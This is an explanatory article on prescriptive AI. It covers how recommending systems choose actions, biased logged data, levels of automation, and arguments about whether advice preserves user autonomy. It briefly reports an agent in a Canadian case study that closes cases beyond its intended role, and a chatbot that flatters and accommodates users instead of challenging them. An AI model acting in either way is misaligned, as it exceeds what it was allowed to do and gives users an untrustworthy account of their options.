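# Prescriptive AI: Systems That Recommend a Choice and Leave the Decision to the User

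## How a system that recommends differs from one that acts

Prescriptive artificial intelligence is software that works out what a person should do and leaves the person to accept or refuse. Examples include a route planner that ranks three ways home, a program that suggests a treatment to a doctor, and a chatbot that answers "should I take this job?" with a yes. An acting system, or agent, carries out the actions it selects without a person approving each one, such as booking a flight or renewing a prescription.

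The word "prescriptive" comes from business analytics, where practitioners distinguish between describing what happened, predicting what will happen, and prescribing what to do. A running watch describes when it displays last month's mileage, predicts when it estimates a marathon time from that mileage, and prescribes when it picks a training programme. People often confuse the last two. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) points out that many recommender systems predict what a user will choose, when it would be more useful to estimate what difference the recommendation makes. For example, recommending a film makes no difference if the user would have watched it anyway.

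No definition is generally accepted. Farias and Moratori (2025), in *Prescriptive Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system is prescriptive only if the person can inspect the reasons for a recommendation, challenge them and choose something else. Almost any use of the term includes the freedom to choose something else, but requiring inspectable reasons is much stricter. That requirement would exclude black-box models, whose workings nobody can read, and so most of the chatbots that people now ask for advice. A wider definition fits actual use better: a prescriptive system selects or ranks courses of action for a person, who then decides.

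### The rule for choosing an action

The standard rule comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(Y(a)) \mid X = x\,\right]$$

The rule is easiest to read from the inside out. The letter $a$ stands for an action the system could recommend, such as one of several training programmes. $Y(a)$ is what would happen to the user after that action, which nobody knows in advance. The utility function $u$ turns an outcome into one number for how good or bad it is. $X$ stands for the facts the system records about its users, and $x$ for their values for one user, such as her age, weekly mileage and old injuries. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average utility over the possible outcomes for people like her, weighted by probability. $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest average, which is $a^*(x)$. Bertsimas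 and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, write the same rule with a cost to minimise instead of a utility to maximise.

A hypothetical running app offers three programmes. Programme A takes 6 minutes off a runner's marathon time on average and carries a 20% risk of injury. B takes off 4 minutes with a 5% risk, and C takes off 2 minutes with a 2% risk. To compare them, the app needs a value for an injury in minutes. If an injury counts as 10 lost minutes, A scores 6 − 0.20 × 10 = 4.

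| Programme | Minutes saved | Injury risk | Score if an injury counts as 10 minutes | Score at 20 minutes | Score at 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20% | **4.0** | 2.0 | −8.0 |
| B | 4 | 5% | 3.5 | **3.0** | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2% | 1.8 | 1.6 | **0.6** |

The app recommends A when an injury is weighted at 10 minutes and B when it is weighted at 20. The recommendation switches to B at about 13 minutes and to C at about 67. The runner's body, the programmes and the estimated outcomes are the same in every column, and the advice changes because the weight given to an injury changes.

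The weight given to an injury is a value judgement, and the runner may never have made it. In *A Theory of Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish prediction, which supplies the probabilities, from "judgment", which means working out what each outcome would be worth. Judgment in their model takes effort, because somebody has to think each possibility through. In a running app, probably either a developer picked a default or nobody made the judgement at all. Leaving injuries out of the calculation gives them a weight of zero, so A always comes out ahead.

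A chatbot usually has no such number written down, but its recommendation still implies a range for it. Anyone who accepts the estimates above and recommends A to a runner is treating an injury as worth less than about 13 minutes, even if the figure never came up.

A system can't avoid these problems by planning around the most likely result, even if it predicts well. For each of the three programmes that result is no injury, so an app that planned this way would recommend A to everybody, including a runner who would rather give up the sport than risk another torn tendon. Bertsimas and Kallus found a related failure in a simulated shipping problem with five warehouses and twelve destinations. When plans were based on a single best forecast of demand, costs stayed needlessly high even with more data, because the forecast left out the remaining uncertainty.

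Their own method, which weights past cases by their similarity to the present one, did approach the best possible plan. They also tried it on the stock decisions of a media distributor that ships about a billion units a year, where it closed 88% of the gap between ordering without the extra data and ordering with perfect foresight. The result is impressive, but the company already knew what it wanted to minimise, which makes its case easier than the runner's.

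*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) describes decision theory as a logic of internal consistency, a benchmark against which to compare what people do. Given the app's estimates, the theory can show a runner that choosing programme A is inconsistent with treating an injury as equivalent to 20 minutes, but she still has to decide whether to change that value or the programme.

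### Why records of past choices mislead

The example took the injury risks as given. A real app would have to estimate them, most likely from its log of earlier users. That log records what happened to each runner on the programme she picked, but not what would have happened on the other two. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) calls this the central challenge of learning from such data.

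The gap in the data would matter less if users chose at random, but fitter runners pick harder programmes. Suppose half of the app's users are seasoned runners and half are novices. On programme A, 5% of the seasoned runners and 35% of the novices get hurt, which averages out at the 20% in the table. Because A is the harder programme, seasoned runners make up nine in ten of the people who chose it, and the injury rate in the log is 8%. If an injury counts as a loss of 20 minutes, A appears to score 4.4 against 3 for B, so the app recommends A to everyone, including novices, for whom its true score is −1.

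Recording each runner's experience fixes this mistake, because the app can then compare novices with novices and recommend B to them and A to experienced runners. The condition $X = x$ in the formula represents this restriction to similar runners. The fix works only if $X$ includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Bertsimas and Kallus call this assumption ignorability, and they show that without some such assumption the data alone cannot identify the best action. They consider it safe enough for a firm's own past decisions, because managers based those decisions on facts the firm could also record. They contrast this with people who choose their own treatment for hidden reasons, as runners do. For example, a runner with a sore knee avoids programme A, but the app does not record knee problems.

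Institutional records have a similar problem. *SCOPE* (2025), which is about recommending steps in a business process, gives the example of a bank whose data reflect its existing loan strategy, so the customers who received an offer differ from those who did not. *COAT* also requires positivity, which means that each kind of person must have had some chance of each action. If no novice ever tried programme A, the log contains no data on how it affects novices. The usual remedy is a deliberate experiment, which here would mean putting some novices on a programme that injures a third of them.

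A cruder approach ignores outcomes and trains a model to copy people's choices. Farias and Moratori prove that such a model, given unlimited data, converges on the behaviour of the people it copies, including their biases. Their test case is football substitutions, where they cite earlier models that match coaches' decisions about 70% of the time. That figure measures agreement with coaches, who may be substituting too late. The theorem is sound, but it nearly restates what copying means, and it assumes that the prescriptive system already has the correct utility function. Farias and Moratori also claim in a corollary that the prescriptive system gains at least the full size of the bias on average, but their proof supports only that size multiplied by how often the biased situation arises.

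Advice is harder to check than a forecast because there is no true answer to compare it with. Hüllermeier (2021) observes in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* that tomorrow's weather will exist whatever the forecaster predicted, but there is no true dietary plan for an athlete to discover. Even the best plan is impossible to verify for one person, since she would have to live through all the others too. If an app recommends plan B to a runner, estimating a 5% risk of injury, and she tears a muscle, B may still have been the right advice, because one in twenty such runners gets hurt even if the estimate is correct. But if 15% of the runners on B got hurt, the app's estimate was wrong, and perhaps its advice was too. Farias and Moratori therefore go too far in concluding that outcomes should play no part in judging a recommendation.

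### Reporting an action and executing it

The best-known statement of the difference between advising and acting comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an organisation that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. He described two kinds of program, which he called tools and agents. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other actions that score well, whereas an agent executes the action.

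Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculating an action from executing it, and so could run almost any software as a tool. He used the distinction to argue that very powerful software would be much less dangerous as a tool.

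If the running app only recommends, it displays "B, 4 minutes, 5% risk" with A and C underneath. If it acts, it enrols the runner in B and rearranges her calendar. Both versions make the same calculation and give the same weight to an injury. If that weight is wrong, the advisory version gives bad advice and the agent does the wrong thing. The runner has a chance to catch the error only in the advisory version, and only if the summary gives her enough information to notice it.

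Present-day agents do much more than execute one action. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the technical documentation of six developers, including OpenAI, Google Cloud and Anthropic, to define an agentic system. Such a system perceives its context, plans, and carries out many steps through tools and other software, with minimal human intervention once it has its objectives. A recommendation gives the user one point at which to refuse, while a forty-step plan has forty such points, and the designer decides how many of them reach the user.

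### The scale of automation

Two categories, recommending and acting, are too few to describe these systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers could share the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a finer scale with ten levels. Some of these levels can be combined without losing the important distinctions.

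| Levels | What the computer does | The running app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the choice entirely to the person | The runner plans her own training |
| 2 to 4 | Offers options, narrows them down or suggests a single one | The app lists A, B and C, or recommends B |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The app enrols her in B after she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | B starts on Monday unless she cancels |
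| 7 to 10 | Acts alone, and differs by level in what it reports afterwards | The app switches her programme and may or may not notify her |

Prescriptive AI occupies levels 2 to 4. Level 5 is a borderline case because the computer carries out each action but a person still decides on it. The difference is clearer between levels 5 and 6, since a runner who ignores the message stays on her old programme at level 5 but is switched to a new one at level 6.

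A chatbot that answers a question sits at levels 2 to 4, usually closer to the single suggestion. But these products no longer stay at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents, of which 12 work through a chat window, 13 are platforms for automating office work and 5 operate a web browser. ChatGPT and Perplexity both appeared in 2022 as systems that answered questions, and their makers later added the ability to act, so the same chat window can now recommend a hotel or book it.

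With a coding agent, the user can move the system along the scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before each step, which is level 5, or proceed on standing approval, which is closer to levels 6 and 7. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Experienced users also interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which covers the same study. They seem to watch the agent work instead of approving each step. Many people now work this way. Anthropic later analysed some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

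Outside software, Utah is piloting an agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs, which *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) examines. Waymo's taxis make all ordinary driving decisions themselves, and remote staff handle the exceptional ones. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses the taxis as an example of AI that makes decisions under human supervision rather than advising a person who decides.

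A system's level of autonomy need not follow from its capability, since designers can make even a very capable system consult the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate this by holding the model, its tools and the user's request fixed and varying only the user's role. Asked about the economic impact of generative AI, their hypothetical agent at the lowest level suggests search queries while the user does the research. Two levels up, it plans and carries out the research itself and consults the user about direction. At the highest level, the user can only observe.

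One weakness of the scale is that it uses a single number to describe a whole job. A research agent may act alone when it searches a hundred websites for evidence, but only recommend an investment. Later researchers split the scale by type of task for reasons like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces that history up to the current frameworks for AI agents.

A system's label may also fail to match what it does in practice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells officials to make it obvious when an agent is suggesting and when it is acting. In one of its case studies, an agent is designed only to draft replies to the public, but the ticketing software can close a case automatically after certain replies. During a busy period, the agent therefore begins closing cases, and some people get incomplete service. Conversely,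 *The Clinician's Veto* concedes that a prescribing agent with proper safeguards, one that abstains when unsure and shows its reasoning, resembles a closely supervised advisory tool.

### Autonomy and reliance

Engineers use "autonomy" to describe a machine, while philosophers use it to describe a person. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user. A person is autonomous when she governs her own choices, which requires values of her own and the competence to judge the options. Reducing the machine's autonomy does not automatically increase the person's. Even with a system that has very little autonomy, a runner exercises little of her own if she accepts every suggestion because she doesn't understand what the programmes involve.

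Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, or following one without grounds for trusting it. The novice who takes programme A based on the misleading log is over-relying. So is a runner who accepts advice from an app she has no reason to trust, even if the advice happens to be sound. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk at the lowest level of agent autonomy, where the user is nominally in charge of everything. The Canadian guide describes how over-reliance develops as busy employees begin to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions, and identifies this as a risk even when the outputs are trustworthy.

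Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting a correct recommendation. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a study of AI in deciding unemployment claims, uses the usual research terms for the two tendencies, automation bias for relying too heavily on a machine's suggestions and algorithm aversion for dismissing useful ones. It adds that people can catch a system's errors only when the system clearly signals how uncertain it is.

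Judging over-reliance or under-reliance requires a standard for the right choice, and here that standard depends on how bad an injury is considered to be. Suppose a runner refuses the app's recommendation, A, and picks B. In the app's records, this looks like under-reliance because A had the higher score. But if she considers an injury as bad as losing 20 minutes and the app treats it as only 10, she has made no mistake. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) similarly warns experimenters that a participant who seems to choose badly may be solving a different problem from the one the researcher had in mind.

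The running app suggests that a user's right to refuse does not settle the ethics of a recommending system. Suppose it displays "We recommend A" and a runner who would give up 20 minutes to avoid an injury accepts. She chose freely but got a programme that is worse by her own values, because she could not see from the screen that she had a reason to refuse. She would be much more likely to use her right to refuse if the app displayed "A if you would give up less than about 13 minutes to avoid an injury, B if more". Hüllermeier similarly suggests that when the user has the final say, a set of promising options or a ranking may support her better than a single answer.

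A longer menu can still omit the best option. If she counts an injury as equivalent to more than 100 minutes, all three programmes score below zero and she would do best to start none of them. She can turn down A, B and C in turn, but the app never mentions starting none as an option.

The person who makes a decision is not always the person it affects. A loan officer who can overrule a system's advice keeps control over his own work, but the applicant has no more say than before.

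People disagree about what respecting a person's choice requires, even when that person alone makes the choice and bears its consequences. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an AI for a resignation letter, effective immediately. He has had a bad day, has little saved and no other job, and says his mind is made up. The AI could write the letter at once, or it could first ask about his savings, his health insurance and the possibility of a leave of absence, at the risk that he feels lectured, and then write whatever he decides. The paper classifies the questions under helpfulness and the immediate letter under the user's autonomy. That is fair if autonomy means getting what one asks for, but if autonomy also requires competence to judge, the questions may serve it too. He makes the final decision in both versions, so a designer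 cannot choose between them by appealing to his right to decide.

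## The case for giving advice and leaving the choice to the user

In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, urges technology companies to build AI that advises people ("AI as adviser") rather than AI that acts for them ("autonomous AI"). The essay appeared in Project Syndicate and the Gulf Times.

Acemoglu accepts that people often decide on impulse or with poor information, and he expects good advice to improve many of those decisions, but he objects to handing the decisions over to AI agents. He argues that people learn and find purpose by deciding, and that agents would bargain more ruthlessly than people do. He also fears that agents would automate more jobs, but this worry about the labour market gives an individual user no reason to keep a particular decision. His case doesn't depend on AI being weak. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel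 laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that he praises the models' work on mathematical proofs and still calls for a change of direction.

### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, defends a similar arrangement for consumers. His *Brave New World?* (2024) defines a "choice engine" as a tool, usually online, that makes one or more recommendations after people give it some information about themselves. A shopper might ask for a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. A chatbot can do the same job. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds. Sunstein, who knows a lot about dogs, thought the answer excellent, although he prefers Labradors to the golden retriever it listed first.

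Sunstein hopes that choice engines will make up for missing information and for biases such as present bias, the tendency to undervalue the future. In one of his examples, many buyers would reject a car that costs $800 more than its rival but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. Gillingham and colleagues, whom Sunstein cites, found that buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could display the five-year cost beside the price, or suggest a car the buyer had never considered.

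Advice that leaves the choice to the user can increase her autonomy by making her better able to judge. A buyer who cares about money but never sees the fuel bill lacks a fact that matters by her own standards. The running app would help its user in the same way if it listed "start no programme" as an option.

Sunstein wants the advice personalised because uniform measures often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

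Only some choice engines leave the choice with the user in the sense used here. Sunstein describes a range that starts with a plain menu, moves to engines that add "are you sure?" messages and extra clicks, and ends with engines that forbid options they classify as harmful. He also says employers use something like a choice engine when they enrol staff in a pension plan and let them leave. This automatic enrolment is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because an employee who does nothing ends up in the plan.

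Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can preserve users' autonomy and respect their dignity, provided the law restrains designers who would exploit them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it supplied ten tactics. One was to display a more expensive, less attractive model beside it as a decoy, which leaves the customer free to refuse both cars.

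Acemoglu and Sunstein each give several reasons for leaving the choice with the user. Four of these need to be considered separately because they depend on different assumptions about the user.

### The user knows things the system does not

Suppose a runner considers an injury as bad as losing 10 minutes, so the app recommends programme A. Her knee has ached for a week, but she never recorded it. The table adds invented figures for how the knee affects her risk.

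| Programme | Minutes saved | Risk the app estimates | Score in the app | Risk with her knee | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20% | **4.0** | 50% | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 5% | 3.5 | 15% | **2.5** |
| C | 2 | 2% | 1.8 | 6% | 1.4 |

If the ache is a real warning, she gains 1.5 minutes by refusing A and taking B. If it is harmless, the app's scores are right and she loses half a minute. On these figures, refusing A is better on average if more than one in four such aches are real warnings. The argument therefore assumes that she has relevant private knowledge, realises that it bears on the choice and doesn't overreact to it. Someone who drops a hard programme at every twinge would do better to follow the app.

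One argument for leaving the choice to the user is that she knows things about her own situation that the system doesn't. This argument is much older than AI. Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, notes that John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek both defended freedom of choice by appealing to what people know. But the user's advantage shrinks if she can pass her knowledge on. An app that asks "any pain this week?" can use her answer in its recommendation.

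In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, Brendan McCord argues that the knowledge Hayek cared about comes into existence only as people act, bear the consequences and adjust. For example, a runner may discover that she hates training before work only when she looks at a programme that requires it, so a questionnaire the week before could not have collected that information. McCord's argument seems good for new or unusual decisions, but weaker for a runner's tenth training plan in a row.

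### The user is entitled to set her own ends

A runner who accepts programme A's risk of injury may care more about her time than another runner does. Under the argument from ends, this weighting is hers to make because she lives with the result. The argument depends on her having values that bear on the choice, or being able to form them, and on the consequences falling mainly on her. It applies even if she is bad at estimating risks, but it doesn't cover the loan officer who decides about somebody else's loan.

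Sunstein accepts only part of this. He thinks people's differing tastes are a reason to insist on a high degree of freedom, but only as a presumption that strong evidence of serious mistakes could overcome. His main example is US fuel economy standards. Obama administration officials estimated that one set of standards would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, 84% of it fuel savings for drivers. If buyers neglect those savings, Sunstein thinks the figure could justify a mandate. Someone who believes people are entitled to choose their own goals would need more than that, since a buyer may know about the savings and still prefer a faster car.

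Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe a hypothetical adviser that would gather facts and work out which option best fits moral principles supplied by the user. They observe that people often fail to meet their own standards because they lack time or information. For example, a shopper who cares about animals buys eggs because of the picture on the box. The adviser would tell her which eggs are really free-range, and could rank the others by how well they fit her principles. Its advice is always conditional on the user's principles.

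Few people could write down their principles, so the adviser would ask the user what she thinks is right in various situations and infer rules from her answers. Giubilini and Savulescu claim that such advice would both respect and enhance her autonomy, because she would act on her own values more often.

Proponents of prescriptive AI expect some of its advice to be unwelcome. A user who says she wants to do as much good as possible may learn that she should give away half her income. She could accept a duty to give that much, decide to give a third, or conclude that she doesn't hold the principle after all. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". Refusing the advice is one way she finds out what her goals are.

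The claim about autonomy is convincing in the egg example but less so for two other features of the proposal. First, a user could choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic adviser with rules entered by a Catholic expert, without knowing what those rules are. Second, Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the adviser might also persuade people to move towards better moral codes, which goes well beyond applying the principles they already hold. The built-in limits, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal, are easier to defend because they protect other people.

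### A refusal stops an error and tells the designer something

Acemoglu's bargaining example shows how a refusal can prevent harm. Suppose a component is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller $40 to make. Any price in between leaves both better off, and two people would probably settle near the middle. An autonomous agent trained never to give way could offer $41 and wait, and a seller with no other customer would have to accept. If the seller has a similar agent that insists on $99, the two sides make no deal and lose the $60 they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

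An AI adviser might recommend the same $41 price, but the buyer could choose to be less harsh. Even that possibility gives the seller a reason to keep negotiating. But the example assumes that the buyer is gentler than the machine, even though the buyer profits from the low price. Acemoglu thinks most people have neither the nerve nor the wish to bargain that hard, but a purchasing manager with a quarterly target might have both.

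A refusal can also help the designer correct the system, but the reason for it is ambiguous. If a runner believes the app's figures and picks B over A, the designer can infer that she considers an injury equivalent to more than about 13 minutes. The runner with the sore knee makes the same choice while considering an injury equivalent to only 10 minutes, and the two refusals look identical in the log. A designer who assumed both runners were cautious would raise the weight on injuries for both and never learn that the app should ask about knees.

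This argument holds only if the user is more likely to notice an error than to reject good advice, and if someone records her reasons for refusing and acts on them. The designer would learn more from a refusal if the user could explain it in a text box labelled "why not?"

### Choosing keeps people practised

Acemoglu thinks that making decisions and considering how they turn out sustains a person's sense of agency, even when the advice comes from a machine. Mill argued similarly, in a passage McCord quotes against Sunstein, that a person who merely follows custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mill compared judgement to a muscle that needs use. The argument applies only if the user weighs the options herself, because tapping "accept" doesn't exercise her judgement. Heavy use of advice may also cause deskilling, the loss of an ability that a system has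 taken over.

Acemoglu's own later work gives a reason to doubt that advisers keep people practised. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. People who study a question acquire both kinds, and some of the general knowledge passes to everyone else. The AI in the model recommends what suits each person's situation, and the person combines that recommendation with what they have learned and makes the decision themselves.

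People who get recommendations from AI study less, and at first they are no worse off. But their studying had also added to general knowledge. As that knowledge shrinks, further study becomes less useful, because facts about one's own situation are hard to apply without general understanding, so people study even less. If the recommendations are accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that personalised advice would by then be useless. It describes a policy that follows from the model: a temporary moratorium on such AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

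That is a drastic remedy to base on a model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their effort, and the model doesn't measure whether they do. The Stone Center summary says damage is likely to be smaller in professions with compulsory training, and that better sharing of human knowledge, for instance through public forums, always helps. Still, the model is a serious problem for the argument from practice, because the people in it stop learning even though they all keep the final say.

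### How good the advice is

The case for advisers also depends on the advice being worth having. Recent comparisons suggest that people rate AI advice above advice from ordinary people.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. For each, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly ranked reply, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling and personal training rated the replies without knowing their sources. The raters preferred both models to the Reddit users, and the gap widened when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure, so general progress in AI need not produce a better adviser.

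Presentation probably explains part of the gap. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the top Reddit replies while keeping their message. The revised Reddit replies ranked first overall, ahead of revised GPT-4o replies, though the GPT-4o replies still led on expected long-term benefit. The revision also lengthened the average Reddit reply from 113 words to 317.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested live conversations with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants talked to the model, another participant or nobody, then decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the model as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Donations averaged £26 with the model, £28 with a human adviser and £30 with no adviser, but these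 differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The model was also more agreeable than the human advisers, affirming what the user was doing in 87% of conversations compared with their 47%, and it never openly challenged anyone. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with users, it suggested donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The researchers conclude that it had accommodated the users' point of view.

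Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser helps people examine their principles partly by giving answers they resist. This model rarely gave such answers, although adapting to the user might seem to respect her ends. The ratings measure how good advice looks to a reader or a user. Neither study checked whether following the advice left anyone better off or included professional advisers giving advice in their own field. The results also do not settle who should decide, because the studies compare AI with other advisers and leave out the user's own judgement.

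### Choosing between options one cannot assess

McCord's main objection is that the right to refuse means little to a person who can't judge what she is refusing. A new runner who knows only the names of the three programmes can decline A, but she has no idea whether she should.

Three of the arguments are much weaker in her case. She still knows that her knee hurts, but she may not realise that it matters, and the app could learn about the pain by asking. Her private knowledge is therefore a reason to question her carefully, and a much weaker reason to give her the final say. Her refusals don't reliably stop errors either. If the app is right nine times in ten and she refuses at random, she blocks nine good recommendations for every bad one, and the designer learns nothing from her refusals. Choosing blindly doesn't give her useful practice. A beginner has to make some choices before she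 can judge them well, but she learns from them only if she finds out how they went, and a marathon plan takes months to produce a result.

The argument from ends still holds, because it doesn't depend on the user's skill. A patient who can't read her own scan can still say whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh treatment. A new runner can say how bad an injury would be for her, even if she doesn't know how likely one is.

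The user still has a right to set the weights, however, and a "decline" button is a poor way to exercise it. The app would serve her better by asking how many minutes an injury is worth to her, or by showing the points at which its advice changes. Acemoglu (2023) proposed similar features in slides for a White House advisory council. He wanted language models to give reliability scores with their sources, and to let people question the reasoning and run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes.

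Such features don't remove another of McCord's worries. Sunstein's choice engines are supposed to correct biases, so somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes count as biases. If a runner says she would risk a torn tendon for a personal best, the app could treat that as an ambition or as present bias. It could show her two recommendations, one based on the weight she gave to a personal best and one corrected for the supposed bias, and let her say which reflects her values. If it shows only the corrected one, she may accept it without knowing that the app has replaced her values.

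## The case that a recommendation already makes much of the choice

A new runner who can't judge training programmes will probably accept the one her app recommends, so the app's designer has in effect chosen for her. Critics of prescriptive AI argue that this happens often and that the right to refuse protects a user's control much less than it seems to.

### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed the distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* to explain how firms work. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

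In their model, a subordinate investigates some projects and suggests his favourite to his boss, who can approve it, pick another or do nothing. If she has studied the projects, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she approves his suggestion, because some of the projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. She does this even though she knows his aims differ from hers.

The same reasoning applies to a runner and her app. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the effort of studying, is

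$$E \cdot B + (1 - E) \cdot e \cdot \alpha B$$

Here $E$ is the chance that she has studied the programmes well enough to choose for herself, and $B$ is what her best programme is worth to her. $e$ is the chance that the app finds the programme its makers most want her to take, and $\alpha$ is the average fraction of $B$ that she gets from that programme. Suppose she studies one choice in ten, the app always finds its makers' favourite, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. She then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of $B$. If she refused the app's recommendation whenever she was uninformed, she would get 10%.

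So she accepts, and the app's makers control nine choices in ten. If $\alpha$ were only 0.2, her benefit would fall to 28%, but accepting would still be better for her than refusing, so she would accept just as often. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the advice serves her.

Real authority shifts further towards the adviser when the person in charge has too many decisions or too little time. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Someone who asks a chatbot about forty things a day is in a similar position. A firm benefits when bosses rarely overrule their subordinates, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. Refusing an app's advice doesn't reduce the work its software does, so a runner who stops checking that advice mainly saves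 time.

The right to refuse can even make the advice worse. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the user's preferences among the options but ignores what she would gain by taking none of them. When that gain is moderate, he tilts his advice towards options that look better to her when he recommends them, even if another option would be better for both him and her. Suppose a running app can recommend programme A or programme B. B is best for the runner but sounds dull, and the app's makers mainly want her to start a programme. They may have the app recommend A because she is less likely to turn it down.

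### The means of steering

Even a user who studies the options sees them as the system presents them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung centres her criticism on this point. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes "decision-guidance", in which software arranges the information to prompt the choice its designers prefer.

The designer first influences the choice by deciding which options appear. Yeung cites figures from 2015 showing that an average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined what she saw. The running app also narrows the choice when it never lists "start no programme". Even a well-chosen list can mislead. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that displays the two products with the highest true value for a shopper. When she compares them, she may give too much weight to the difference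 that stands out and pick the worse one. An agent that bought the better product for her would avoid that mistake, although shoppers' overall gain would depend on how firms changed their prices.

The order of options matters because people stop reading. A search engine may rank hundreds of thousands of pages, but most users look only at the first page or two of results. Google puts paid listings at the top.

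When people do nothing, the default determines the outcome, as with the pension enrolment that Sunstein describes. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of Uber, whose app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, so drivers keep working unless they decide to stop.

Framing can steer people with true statements. The running app could report that one runner in twenty gets hurt on programme B, or that 95% finish it uninjured. Uber told drivers things like "you're $10 away from making $330", which turned an arbitrary figure into a goal.

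That message was more effective because such prompts appeared when drivers tried to log off. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt insecure. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting advertisements. A running app could also use timing by offering its hardest programme on the evening after a personal best.

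Personal data allows designers to fit all of these to one user and keep adjusting them, which Yeung calls a hypernudge. An ordinary nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's financial incentives. When a cafeteria puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake, every customer sees the same display. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which also slows ambulances, with Google Maps, which tracks each driver and the traffic around her. If she ignores a turn, the software suggests a new route. Her data also go back to the company, which can use them to adjust what it shows other people.

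Yeung's examples show how the mechanism works but don't measure how many choices it changes. The user benefits in some of them, since a driver who ignores a turn probably does want a new route.

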